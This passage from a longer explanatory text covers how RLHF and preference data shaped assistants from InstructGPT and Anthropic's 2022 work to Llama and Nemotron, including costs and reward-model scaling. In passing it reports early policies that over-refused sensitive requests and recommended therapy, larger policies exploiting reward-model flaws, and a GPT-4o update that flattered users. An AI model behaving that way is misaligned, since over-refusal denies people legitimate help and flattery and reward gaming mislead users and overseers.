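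The small InstructGPT model was not more capable than GPT-3, which scored higher on all eight tests of reading, reasoning, sentiment and translation that Ouyang and colleagues ran, with and without examples in the prompt. On HellaSwag without examples, GPT-3 got 78% right and the small InstructGPT got 55%, almost the same as an untuned GPT-3 of that size. The small model was not clearly more truthful either. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common myths, human evaluators rated it slightly below the untuned model of its size, although the larger InstructGPT models did improve.

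The small model won because GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task, and raters mark down such answers however much the model knows about the subject. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reports an example from Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might list theories to explain, such as gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if it were continuing a web page. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them home. In another case, given a French prompt for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories.

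The prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. Türkoğlu points out that the preference for InstructGPT still did not establish how useful the models were for engineering work.

Besides giving an overall verdict, raters checked for invented information in tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text. They found it in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's, with all model sizes pooled.

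Tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain it. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that putting more resources into tuning existing models was better than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. That restriction matters because a customer who needed accurate translation would still have wanted the large model, even though tuning made the models much more pleasant to use.

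In January 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its API customers. The company said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product.

### Separate data for helpfulness and harm

OpenAI's raters weighed helpfulness and harm in a single ranking. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for each in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Raters held open-ended conversations with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn, they chose between two replies and continued from the one they picked, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour,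 for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply.

Anthropic largely let the raters decide what counted as helpful or harmful. It chose them by spot-checking their writing, on the theory that people who hold interesting conversations are also good judges of replies. They agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study. The two figures come from different tasks, and open conversation may be harder to judge. But the raters also made some basic mistakes, such as often preferring replies with web addresses that did not work, even though the instructions warned them about invented websites.

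Anthropic also prepared its models differently, using no human-written example answers. The researchers put exemplary conversations before a model's input, recorded its predictions, and trained models to make the same predictions without the conversations. For reinforcement learning, they took 137,000 prompts from the raters' conversations and had a language model write another 369,000 after seeing about ten good human-written ones. The policies learned about as efficiently from the artificial prompts as from the real ones, which suggests that a shortage of prompts need not limit the method. The researchers trained policies and reward models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

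To measure how far helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons and varied the proportion that came from each task. A model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. A model that does worse than chance has learned to prefer the wrong response more often than the right one. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour fuller answers will also favour a fuller plan for a bank robbery.

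Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data could learn both aims, and large ones did so more easily. Making the harmlessness comparisons count ten times as much in training lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and by only 1.5% in the largest. Larger reward models are probably better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, so they can apply a different standard to each.

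The conflict was harder to resolve in the policies. Early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers blamed how they had collected the data. Refusing earns a high harmlessness score and is much easier to learn than being helpful. Because raters had picked the worst reply in the harmful conversations, the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a bad request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The researchers recommended that others ask raters to pick the best reply in both tasks.

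Even the final models showed a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. When raters judged helpfulness alone, they preferred models trained only to be helpful, but these were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Raters reversed this order in one evaluation, which compared the models' replies with ideal replies that Anthropic paid professional writers to write. They preferred the replies of the model trained for both aims to the writers' 56% of the time, and those of the helpfulness-only model 51% of the time. The researchers gave this result little weight because they considered many of the writers' questions too easy, and the writers' prompts differed from raters' usual conversations.

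### Retraining on fresh comparisons

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project collected comparisons in batches so that the reward model stayed accurate as the policy changed. Bai and colleagues made this a weekly cycle, which they ran for about five weeks. Each week they had raters compare answers from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so they kept several versions of the policy in use at once.

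By the end, they had three collections of helpfulness comparisons. The first had 44,000, mostly between answers from the starting model, the second had 52,000 between answers chosen by best-of-n, usually with n = 16, and the third had 22,000 between answers from the weekly policies. The final reward model predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on the first collection, 70% on the second and 67% on the third, so good answers were harder to tell apart.

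Raters clearly preferred the policies from the weekly cycle to earlier ones. But the newer policies were also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies for helpfulness with identical settings and the same number of comparisons. One used 44,000 comparisons from the first collection, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three collections. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on all three.

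This is good evidence that comparisons between better answers are more useful than the same number between weaker ones. It does not isolate the effect of weekly retraining, because a third of the second policy's data came from best-of-n, which doesn't require a retrained policy. Bai and colleagues also think the quality of the raters' work probably improved during the project, which would have made the later comparisons better whichever model wrote the answers.

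### Which models lost ability

Bai and colleagues tested all seven model sizes on reading, general knowledge and common sense. After RLHF, the small models scored much worse. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no examples and scored about the same as before when it did. Anthropic calls the improvement an "alignment bonus" and achieved it without using pretraining text during reinforcement learning.

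The gain appeared only when the prompt contained no worked examples, so RLHF probably gave the large models the same help that examples do, making it easier to recognise what kind of answer was needed, and did not add much knowledge. Results on programming fit this explanation. RLHF on ordinary conversation improved the code written by a 52-billion-parameter model already trained on Python, but putting sample conversations in the prompt of the same model without RLHF worked slightly better.

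The experiment's design may partly explain the losses in small models. Nearly all the comparisons were between answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model had trained on few answers like a small model's. The researchers also listed the options in multiple-choice questions, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

OpenAI's results do not show the same pattern, so size alone does not prevent the alignment tax. On all four tests in the table above, PPO without pretraining text lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's score more than it lowered the smaller models' scores. On SQuADv2, scores fell by about 11 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10 at 6 billion and 18 at 175 billion.

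The kind of test may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's largest losses were on tests where the model writes an answer and a program compares its wording with a reference, so an assistant that has learned to answer in full sentences could lose points for correct answers. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice, and its large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer. But both companies used HellaSwag, and Anthropic's large models gained on it while OpenAI's lost a few points until the researchers mixed in pretraining text. The SFT stage may also have contributed, since OpenAI's SFT model had already lost ground on HellaSwag before any reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's models had no such stage. Neither company ran an experiment to separate these causes.

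### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. For SFT, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could consult suggestions written by a model, so the example answers were no longer purely human work. For the reward model, OpenAI recorded conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

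ChatGPT's training data was conversational, as Anthropic's already was. Only 8% of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model were chat. In a sample conversation published by OpenAI, ChatGPT suggests a possible fix for a user's program, says it can't be sure this is the problem, and asks what happens when the code runs. A model trained mainly on single instructions has few examples of asking for missing information and waiting for the reply.

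ChatGPT was open to the general public, and OpenAI also wanted their feedback to help it build better systems. For most of the InstructGPT project, the company had admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its employees, and the researchers acknowledged that this biased the prompts towards its own circles.

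## How production pipelines use preference data

The InstructGPT recipe had three steps: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and PPO. Later developers repeated these steps, changed their order and added training on checkable rewards around them. The number of comparisons they bought ranged from none to far more than OpenAI or Anthropic had used in 2022. To find out what the extra comparisons added, a developer would have to train the same model with fewer.

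### Llama 2: comparisons in weekly batches

Meta released Llama 2-Chat, an assistant with up to 70 billion parameters, in July 2023 and described its training in *Llama 2* (2023). Researchers compared 180 human-written SFT examples with the SFT model's own answers and found that the model's were often just as good. Meta therefore stopped collecting SFT data after 27,540 examples and shifted its annotation effort to preference comparisons. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as Anthropic released from its 2022 project.

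Each rater wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model and chose one. Raters also marked how much better it was, on a four-level scale. Meta added this information to the reward model's loss as a margin m, which was larger for clearer preferences:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, the ordinary loss is 0.31. A margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.69, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

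Like Anthropic, Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, but it also trained a separate reward model on each. During PPO, the policy received the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A high helpfulness score therefore could not offset a low safety score. In Meta's tests, 55% of unsafe answers scored below this threshold, and 89% of the answers that scored below it were unsafe.

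It is less clear that two reward models were needed. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model predicted raters' choices 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model was only slightly better, at 64.5% against 62.8%. Anthropic had also found that large reward models could learn both helpfulness and safety from mixed data.

Meta collected comparisons every week and used them to train five successive versions of the assistant. As in Anthropic's weekly cycle, Meta gathered comparisons on the latest version before tuning the next one, so that the reward model stayed accurate. It also included answers from the previous version, which let it check without extra work that the new one had not become worse.

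Until the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling, which is best-of-n followed by SFT on the winning answers. The 70-billion-parameter model generated the answers for the smaller models as well as for itself. One version learned only from its predecessor's samples and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best samples from all the earlier versions. Later it ran PPO on top of rejection sampling for 200 to 400 iterations, which comes to between 18 and 37 hours for the largest model at about 330 seconds per iteration.

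With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators found a smaller difference, with 36% wins and 31.5% ties on prompts that included no coding or reasoning. Scores rose with each version, but so did the number of comparisons, the quality of the reward model and the supply of prompts, and Meta also changed the algorithm, so the scores don't isolate the contribution of the last few hundred thousand comparisons. Meta's plot of reward-model accuracy against data volume isolates the effect of volume better, but it measures the reward model rather than the assistant.

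### Llama 3: repeated rounds of DPO

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training for Meta's models of up to 405 billion parameters. Each round began with raters comparing answers from several recent models. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons it had collected so far. The best available model then wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model chose one for the SFT data. After SFT on these and other examples, Meta ran DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.

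For Llama 3, the reward model now selected training examples instead of scoring a policy during reinforcement learning, so the tuning was preference-based but not, strictly speaking, RLHF. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computation on large models and gave better results, especially on tests of following exact instructions. Repeating the whole cycle kept DPO's training data current, because the newest comparisons were between answers much like those the current policy would write.

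For Llama 3, Meta also became more selective about its data, training only on pairs from the top two of four levels of preference strength. The Llama 2 helpfulness model had predicted raters' choices 80.7% of the time when they called an answer "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time at the lowest level, barely above chance. Meta also dropped the margin from the loss because it helped less as the data grew. Raters could now edit the answer they preferred, so some comparisons ranked three answers instead of two.

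The DPO loss depends on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so training can reduce the loss while making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Meta therefore added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the policy for keeping the preferred answer probable. It also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss because some models had started to repeat themselves or stop abruptly. These tokens appear in both answers, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at once.

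Of the comparisons raters made, 82% covered general English conversation, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tools, and 5% other languages. For coding, Meta relied far more on 2.7 million synthetic examples for supervised fine-tuning than on these comparisons. Training the largest model on its own code did not help at first and could make it worse. To fix this, Meta ran the programs, fed the errors back to the model and kept only solutions that passed the tests. It used hardly any human examples for long documents because people took too long to read the documents.

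### RLHF as one stage in a sequence

By late 2025, reinforcement learning on checkable rewards had become a large part of post-training, and developers had to decide where RLHF fitted in. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters in this order after SFT:

1. RLHF on general prompts
2. Following exact instructions
3. Mathematics
4. Competitive programming
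5. Software engineering

They put RLHF first because it made answers less wordy and repetitive. Their models reason at length before answering, within a limit such as 64,000 tokens, so a model that wastes fewer tokens can get further with a hard problem. RLHF raised scores in mathematics and coding even though its prompts included neither. They also ordered training from general to specialised to keep later stages from overwriting specialised skills.

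The researchers excluded mathematics prompts from the RLHF stage because a reward model is less reliable for mathematics than a program that checks the answer. In an early experiment that included them, the score on a mathematics competition fell by 2%. The researchers also used only prompts from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar prompts had produced misleading scores and sometimes made training collapse.

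All the reinforcement learning stages used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that does without the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The same formula works with a test result or a reward model's score, so developers can switch between checkable rewards and RLHF without changing the algorithm.

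NVIDIA changed the order within months. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) puts training on exact instructions first and moves RLHF to the middle, before training on long documents, programming and software engineering. Training on instructions had lowered scores on a test of human preference, whereas RLHF hardly affected instruction-following, so it made sense to use RLHF afterwards to restore those scores. But when RLHF covered quick answers as well as answers with long reasoning, instruction-following fell so far that the model could not fully recover its earlier gains.

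The company concluded that no order is best for every model. Other developers' choices are consistent with this. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes four stages of reinforcement learning, with a reward model for chat and style used only in the last. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes using a reward model throughout a mixed stage covering 21 kinds of task, followed by a separate RLHF stage near the end. It reports that training on one kind of task at a time caused severe losses on others, whereas Wang and colleagues found that later stages rarely caused such losses. The models differed in their SFT data and tasks as well as their schedules, so these results do not show which schedule is better.

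*Nemotron-Cascade 2* directly measures what an RLHF stage added, using ArenaHard v2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. After 100 steps of RLHF, the same model's score rose from 71.5 to 81.7 on hard prompts and from 40.6 to 68.6 on creative writing. After 160 steps the scores were 80.7 and 71.2, so the extra training brought little. This is fairly good evidence that the stage improved answers by the judge's standards. The test does not show how many human comparisons the stage required, because NVIDIA did not vary their number.

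A reward model trained on relatively few human comparisons can also make many more of its own. In the main *Nemotron-Cascade 2* run, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 128 prompts at every step, and a generative reward model compared all 120 possible pairs for each prompt. This produced about 460,000 comparisons over about 30 steps. HelpSteer3, the main human dataset behind the reward model, has about 40,000.

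### Specialists merged into one model

Some developers now train several specialists and merge them. NVIDIA trained more than ten for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), because each subject received too little attention when all of them shared a batch. The specialists act as teachers in a step called on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and each token in it receives the advantage

A = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

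A token with a probability of 0.4 under the teacher and 0.1 under the student has an advantage of log 4, or 1.39, so training makes it more probable. If the two probabilities are reversed, the advantage is −1.39. The student gets a signal for every token, instead of one score for the whole answer. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 52 steps of distillation matched or beat 160 steps of RLHF on ArenaHard v2. That comparison doesn't count the training of the teachers, one of which had itself been trained with RLHF.

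RLHF trains the chat specialist. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, this took several rounds, and after each one NVIDIA looked for weaknesses and chose new prompts to address them. Larger policies had become better at exploiting flaws in the reward model, so the company built a larger generative reward model and trained it on more data. The new reward model can also judge answers by written principles, so developers can change what they reward without collecting new comparisons or retraining the model.

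*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a recent pipeline in which NVIDIA first trained the Super model on checkable rewards and RLHF together. NVIDIA then made an "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF, and distilled it into the final model along with teachers for reasoning, software and images. The alignment teacher supplied the signal for 20% of prompts in the first phase of distillation and 30% in the second, when chat quality was lagging. At this stage, human preferences reach the final model indirectly, through a reward model trained on raters' choices and then a teacher trained with that reward model.

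DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, uses a similar structure. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each expert goes through SFT and then GRPO with reward models suited to its area, and distillation combines the experts into one model.

### Pipelines without new human comparisons

Other developers omit human comparisons or use ones collected by others. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies omitting RLHF on the grounds that a program could check the answer to every prompt in the reinforcement learning data, so a reward model would only have added noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and for agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. It says preference tuning works well for shaping taste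 but poorly for correctness. This is consistent with the Nemotron developers' decision to use RLHF mainly for chat.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) kept the RLHF stage but used an open reward model with 8 billion parameters to score the policy's answers. Some of its prompts came from Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, but the training ignored the choices that Anthropic's raters had made. Human judgement still entered the pipeline through the borrowed reward model. This meant the developers didn't have to pay for new data, but they had to rely on other people's judgement of what makes a good answer.

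### What developers disclose

The table lists what several developers have said about the data behind their preference training.

| Source | Preference data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 new human comparisons, plus public datasets | Two reward models, for rejection sampling and PPO |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | New human comparisons, broken down by subject in percentages | Reward model for choosing SFT examples; DPO |
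| Wang and colleagues | 82,000 pairs, about 46,000 of them from public human-rated datasets | Reward model for RLHF |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | HelpSteer3, public votes from the Arena website, synthetic safety data | Generative reward model for RLHF |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | HelpSteer3, Arena votes and newer human comparisons | Generative reward model, throughout and in a final stage |
| *Rufus-Air* | No new human comparisons | Open reward model for RLHF |

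Nemotron-Cascade used 82,000 preference pairs, one-seventeenth of Meta's total for Llama 2. This does not show that Meta could have used fewer, because Wang and colleagues started from much stronger pretrained models and used language models to construct nearly half of their pairs. They asked a strong model a slightly altered question, then paired its off-topic reply with a weaker model's answer to the original question, so that the reward model could not simply learn to favour the stronger model.

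Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent human preference data published for models. Lambert also says that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular commercial models, but that the exact balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown. The published counts therefore cannot show whether the leading laboratories use more or fewer human comparisons than they did in 2023.

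### Buying comparisons

An outside estimate in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* put the cost of Meta's preference data at about $8 million, out of $20–45 million for the whole project. That is roughly $5.60 for each of the 1,418,091 comparisons. The figure is rough, since the newsletter's first estimate was $20 million, based on a confusion between prompts and turns in a conversation. Comparisons had still become much more expensive since 2017, because reading two long answers takes more time than watching two short video clips. OpenAI's comparisons of such clips in 2017 cost about a cent each at the US minimum wage.

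Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. That would buy about 89,000 comparisons at $5.60 each, although prices vary with the subject. In his example of a six-week contract with weekly deliveries, the developer and the supplier spend the first weeks correcting the instructions, and the developer expects to throw away a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

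Developers cannot always get preference data quickly, even if they have the money, because suppliers can organise only so many qualified people and favour large customers and famous names. Developers have to book raters for mathematics or coding weeks in advance, so a team that falls behind schedule cannot always postpone the work. Lambert also reports that suppliers have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until customers threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid customers from publishing the data they buy, which is one reason so little of it is public.

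Timing is also difficult because raters need to compare answers from the current model, or at least a closely related one, so the model, the rating software and the training code all have to be ready when the raters are. Human-written SFT examples avoid this problem because they are useful whichever model trains on them. In the last weeks of a contract, an inexperienced team may still be collecting comparisons between answers from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks that developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never made it into a final model, which makes spending a poor measure of how much data a model used and an even worse measure of how much the data improved it.

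It is uncertain how fresh the comparisons must be. Meta's experience with Llama 2 and Anthropic's controlled test both favour comparisons between newer, better answers. But Meta also kept older public data in its mixture and saw no harm, and the Nemotron developers trained useful reward models on datasets not built around their own policies. Lambert himself says the need for fresh comparisons is not well documented. A large reward model may score unfamiliar answers more reliably. If so, developers could spend more on computation and less on new comparisons.

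### Feedback from users

Companies could collect comparisons of their current model's answers from users for almost nothing. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two answers and asked which they prefer. When Lambert was shown such a pair, the answers were very close in content, so OpenAI would have learned little from his choice. Companies may train on such choices or use them only to evaluate their models. Meta did not use its own users' data to train Llama 2.

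A thumbs-up is even easier to collect, but it applies to only one answer, so the usual reward-model loss and DPO cannot use it directly. Other methods can, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from answers marked as good or bad. User ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after training based partly on such ratings had made the model flatter people.

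Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and may declare a tie, has become a source of training data as well as a ranking. Visitors choose their own prompts, but no one trains them to judge answers or checks their votes. NVIDIA used Arena votes to train the reward models for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* and *Nemotron 3 Super*, and it aimed the second phase of distillation for Nemotron 3.5 Super partly at Arena-style tests. When a model trained on these votes does well on the same kind of test, the result shows that it has learned what Arena's visitors like, but testing whether other users benefit requires different people and prompts.

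## How reward models improve with more data and more parameters

A developer who wants a better reward model can collect more comparisons or train a larger model on existing ones. Researchers usually measure the result by accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which the reward model gives the rater's preferred answer the higher score (50% for random guessing).

### The gain from each doubling

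In the 2020 summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, using 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Over the full ranges, that is roughly 3 points for eight times as much data and 11 points for a model 80 times larger.

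Larger models were also better at detecting small differences. When raters made small edits to improve a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter one 82.8%, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the two models scored the original higher 92.9% and 97.2% of the time. Length remained a weakness even for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which scored the improved summary higher only 62.6% of the time when the edits made it shorter, compared with 76.4% for people.

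Two years later, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their reward models' accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / (8 × 10^4))

P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons should reach 72%. Bai and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere in the paper they give log 64 as about 4.2, which uses the natural logarithm. If the formula does too, doubling the number of comparisons adds 0.015 × 0.693, or 1.0 percentage point, and doubling the number of parameters adds 0.5 points. In base 10, the gains would be less than half as large.

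The two studies therefore agree closely on the effect of more data, but their estimates of the effect of model size differ almost fourfold. One possible reason is that Anthropic's reward models had already trained on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which may have helped the small models in particular. Neither company tested this explanation.

Both results show slow improvement. Anthropic's formula implies that raising accuracy from 72% to 82% would take about 63 million comparisons, which would cost $350 million at the price per comparison estimated for Llama 2. Achieving the same gain through model size alone would take a model 1.6 million times larger.

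The formula also failed on other data. Bai and colleagues got less regular results when they added the harmlessness comparisons. On OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, they found that accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and they could not fit a simple trend. They suggest this may be because a model of about 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries. If so, a reward model may need to be roughly as capable as the model whose answers it scores, and OpenAI's 1.8 points per doubling could be an average over a flat stretch and a steep one.

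Meta's plot for Llama 2, which covers far more data, shows the accuracy of reward models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters as weekly batches of comparisons accumulated. Larger models did better with the same data, and accuracy was still rising at the last batch. However, for 70 billion parameters and about a million comparisons, Anthropic's formula gives an accuracy of roughly 75%, while Meta's helpfulness model reached only 63.2% on the choices of Meta's own raters, partly because many of the pairs were close in quality. At best, then, a developer can use another project's curve to estimate how fast accuracy will improve, but not how high it will be.

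### What disagreement between raters hides

Disagreement between raters keeps the highest achievable accuracy well below 100%, so 63% or 72% is better than it sounds. The exact limit depends on how the disagreements are spread across the comparisons. Two imaginary sets of 100 comparisons show this, both with the 73% agreement found in the summarisation data.

In the mixed set, raters all agree on 46 obvious comparisons and split evenly on the other 54. Two raters therefore agree on the 46 and, by chance, on half of the 54, which makes 73. A perfect reward model matches a rater's choices equally often, so it scores 73%.

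In the uniform set, every comparison splits raters 84 to 16. Two raters again agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73), but the highest accuracy a reward model can reach is now 84%.

If two raters agree with probability a, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on single labels lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. This ceiling is between 73% and 84% for 73% agreement, and between 77% and 87% for 77% agreement. In the first case, a reward model that scores 73% could be at the ceiling or as much as 11 points below it, and we cannot tell which from its accuracy on single labels.

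Collecting several labels for the same comparison can show which set the real data resembles. In the mixed set, taking the majority of three raters gains nothing, because the majority vote on a toss-up is still a toss-up. In the uniform set, it raises agreement with another person from 73% to 79%. When Stiennon and colleagues tried this on part of their data, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If researchers judge summaries much as raters do, this is close to the result expected in the uniform set, so the ceiling was probably nearer 84% than 73%. Much of the disagreement also seems to have been error that people could correct, since researchers who had discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time. OpenAI still collected only one label for most comparisons so that it could label more of them.

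Noisy labels also make improvements look smaller. In the uniform set, a reward model that picks the majority's choice 80% of the time scores 70%, and one that picks it 90% of the time scores 77%, so a ten-point gain looks like seven. Small gains are also hard to detect because, with about 2,100 test comparisons, the standard error of a score near 70% is one point, as large as the gain from doubling the data.

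The ceiling that rater disagreement puts on a reward model's accuracy also varies. In OpenAI's data, agreement was about 85% for the best raters on the easiest comparisons and about 65% for the weakest raters choosing between two samples from the same tuned policy. As policies improve and their answers become harder to tell apart, a reward model's accuracy can fall even if the model has not become worse.

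It helps to check whether a reward model is calibrated, meaning that raters choose an answer as often as the score difference predicts. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and that those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Calibration has to be read alongside accuracy, since a model that gave every pair a 50% chance could also be calibrated.

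### Fifteen million forum votes

Rater disagreement matters less when the experimenter knows which answer is right. Anthropic's reward models scored 86% on the company's small test of this kind, but a few of their errors were confident and serious. In the worst, the models scored a polished but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections far above an admission of not knowing.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested in *WorldPM* whether much more data would fix such errors. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. In an earlier trial with 800,000 pairs per site, StackExchange had given better results than Reddit or Quora. Models trained only on its mathematics board did almost as well on general tests of human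 preference, so they were learning something broader than the subject matter.

The researchers then measured the reward model's loss on test sets from other sources. The results depended on what the test required.

| Kind of test | What the reward model has to do | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject well-written answers that are off-topic, incomplete or contain planted errors | Loss fell as a power law at every size |
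| Objective | Prefer correct answers in coding, mathematics, science and following instructions | No improvement at 1.5 billion parameters; mixed at 7 billion; steady improvement at 72 billion |
| Subjective | Predict the choices of Arena visitors, trained raters or GPT-4 | Loss soon levelled off or rose at every size |

On the objective tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly in basic programming and in following instructions, but got worse on harder coding and science questions. A developer who experimented only with small models would have concluded that a reward model learns nothing about correctness from forum votes. At 72 billion parameters, the training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which no curve fitted to the earlier part of the run would have predicted.

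Wang and colleagues attribute part of the subjective result to style. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. On unseen StackExchange pairs, they were right 82% of the time when the preferred answer was the longer one and 57% when it was the shorter one. With further training, accuracy stayed about the same when the longer answer was preferred and rose steadily when the shorter one was. A reward model that has stopped favouring length will be worse at predicting the choices of people who still favour it. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests, but more data still did not help.

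Best-of-n gave similar results. The researchers used reward models from different points in training to choose among 256 answers to each prompt, and the chosen answers became shorter as training went on. On Arena-Hard, whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, results improved until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge gets no such instruction, the largest model did best after only 600,000 pairs.

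The subjective tests measure how well StackExchange votes predict other people's tastes, so they do not show that a reward model stops improving when it is trained on more comparisons like those it will score in use. Accuracy on unseen StackExchange pairs kept rising with both data and model size, as it had in the OpenAI and Anthropic studies, where the training and test comparisons also came from the same source.

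Training a reward model on forum votes before ordinary comparisons also helped. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on a human-rated dataset of 7,000 comparisons, earlier training on votes raised its accuracy in predicting Arena visitors' choices from 64.8% to 66.7%. With a different dataset of 800,000 comparisons, the votes raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 68.9%. So cheap data can replace some purchased comparisons, but it helps less as a developer buys more of them.

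The benefit carried over to policies. The team used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter policy with each of two reward models, only one of which had trained on the votes. The policy trained with that reward model scored 64.5 on the company's coding test, against 56.6 for the other policy, and 78.1 on creative writing, against 73.5. Their AlpacaEval scores were nearly the same.

### Learning to tell policies apart

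Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, removed preferences from the first stage of training altogether. Their method, POLAR, trains a reward model to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model. For each prompt x, one model writes answers A1 and A2, and a different model writes B. The reward model reads the prompt with two answers at a time and minimises

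loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, A1, A2) − r(x, A1, B))

which rewards it for giving the higher score to the two answers with the same author. Nobody has to say which answer is better, so developers can produce as much training data as they can afford to generate.

Human raters then rank three answers to each prompt, and the best one becomes a reference. The reward model learns to score the second-best answer as closer to the reference than the worst one is. During reinforcement learning, every prompt also needs a reference answer, and the policy receives more reward the more its answer resembles the reference in the ways raters care about.

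The researchers trained five models, from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted power laws for the loss L on unseen data, with N the number of parameters and C the computation used:

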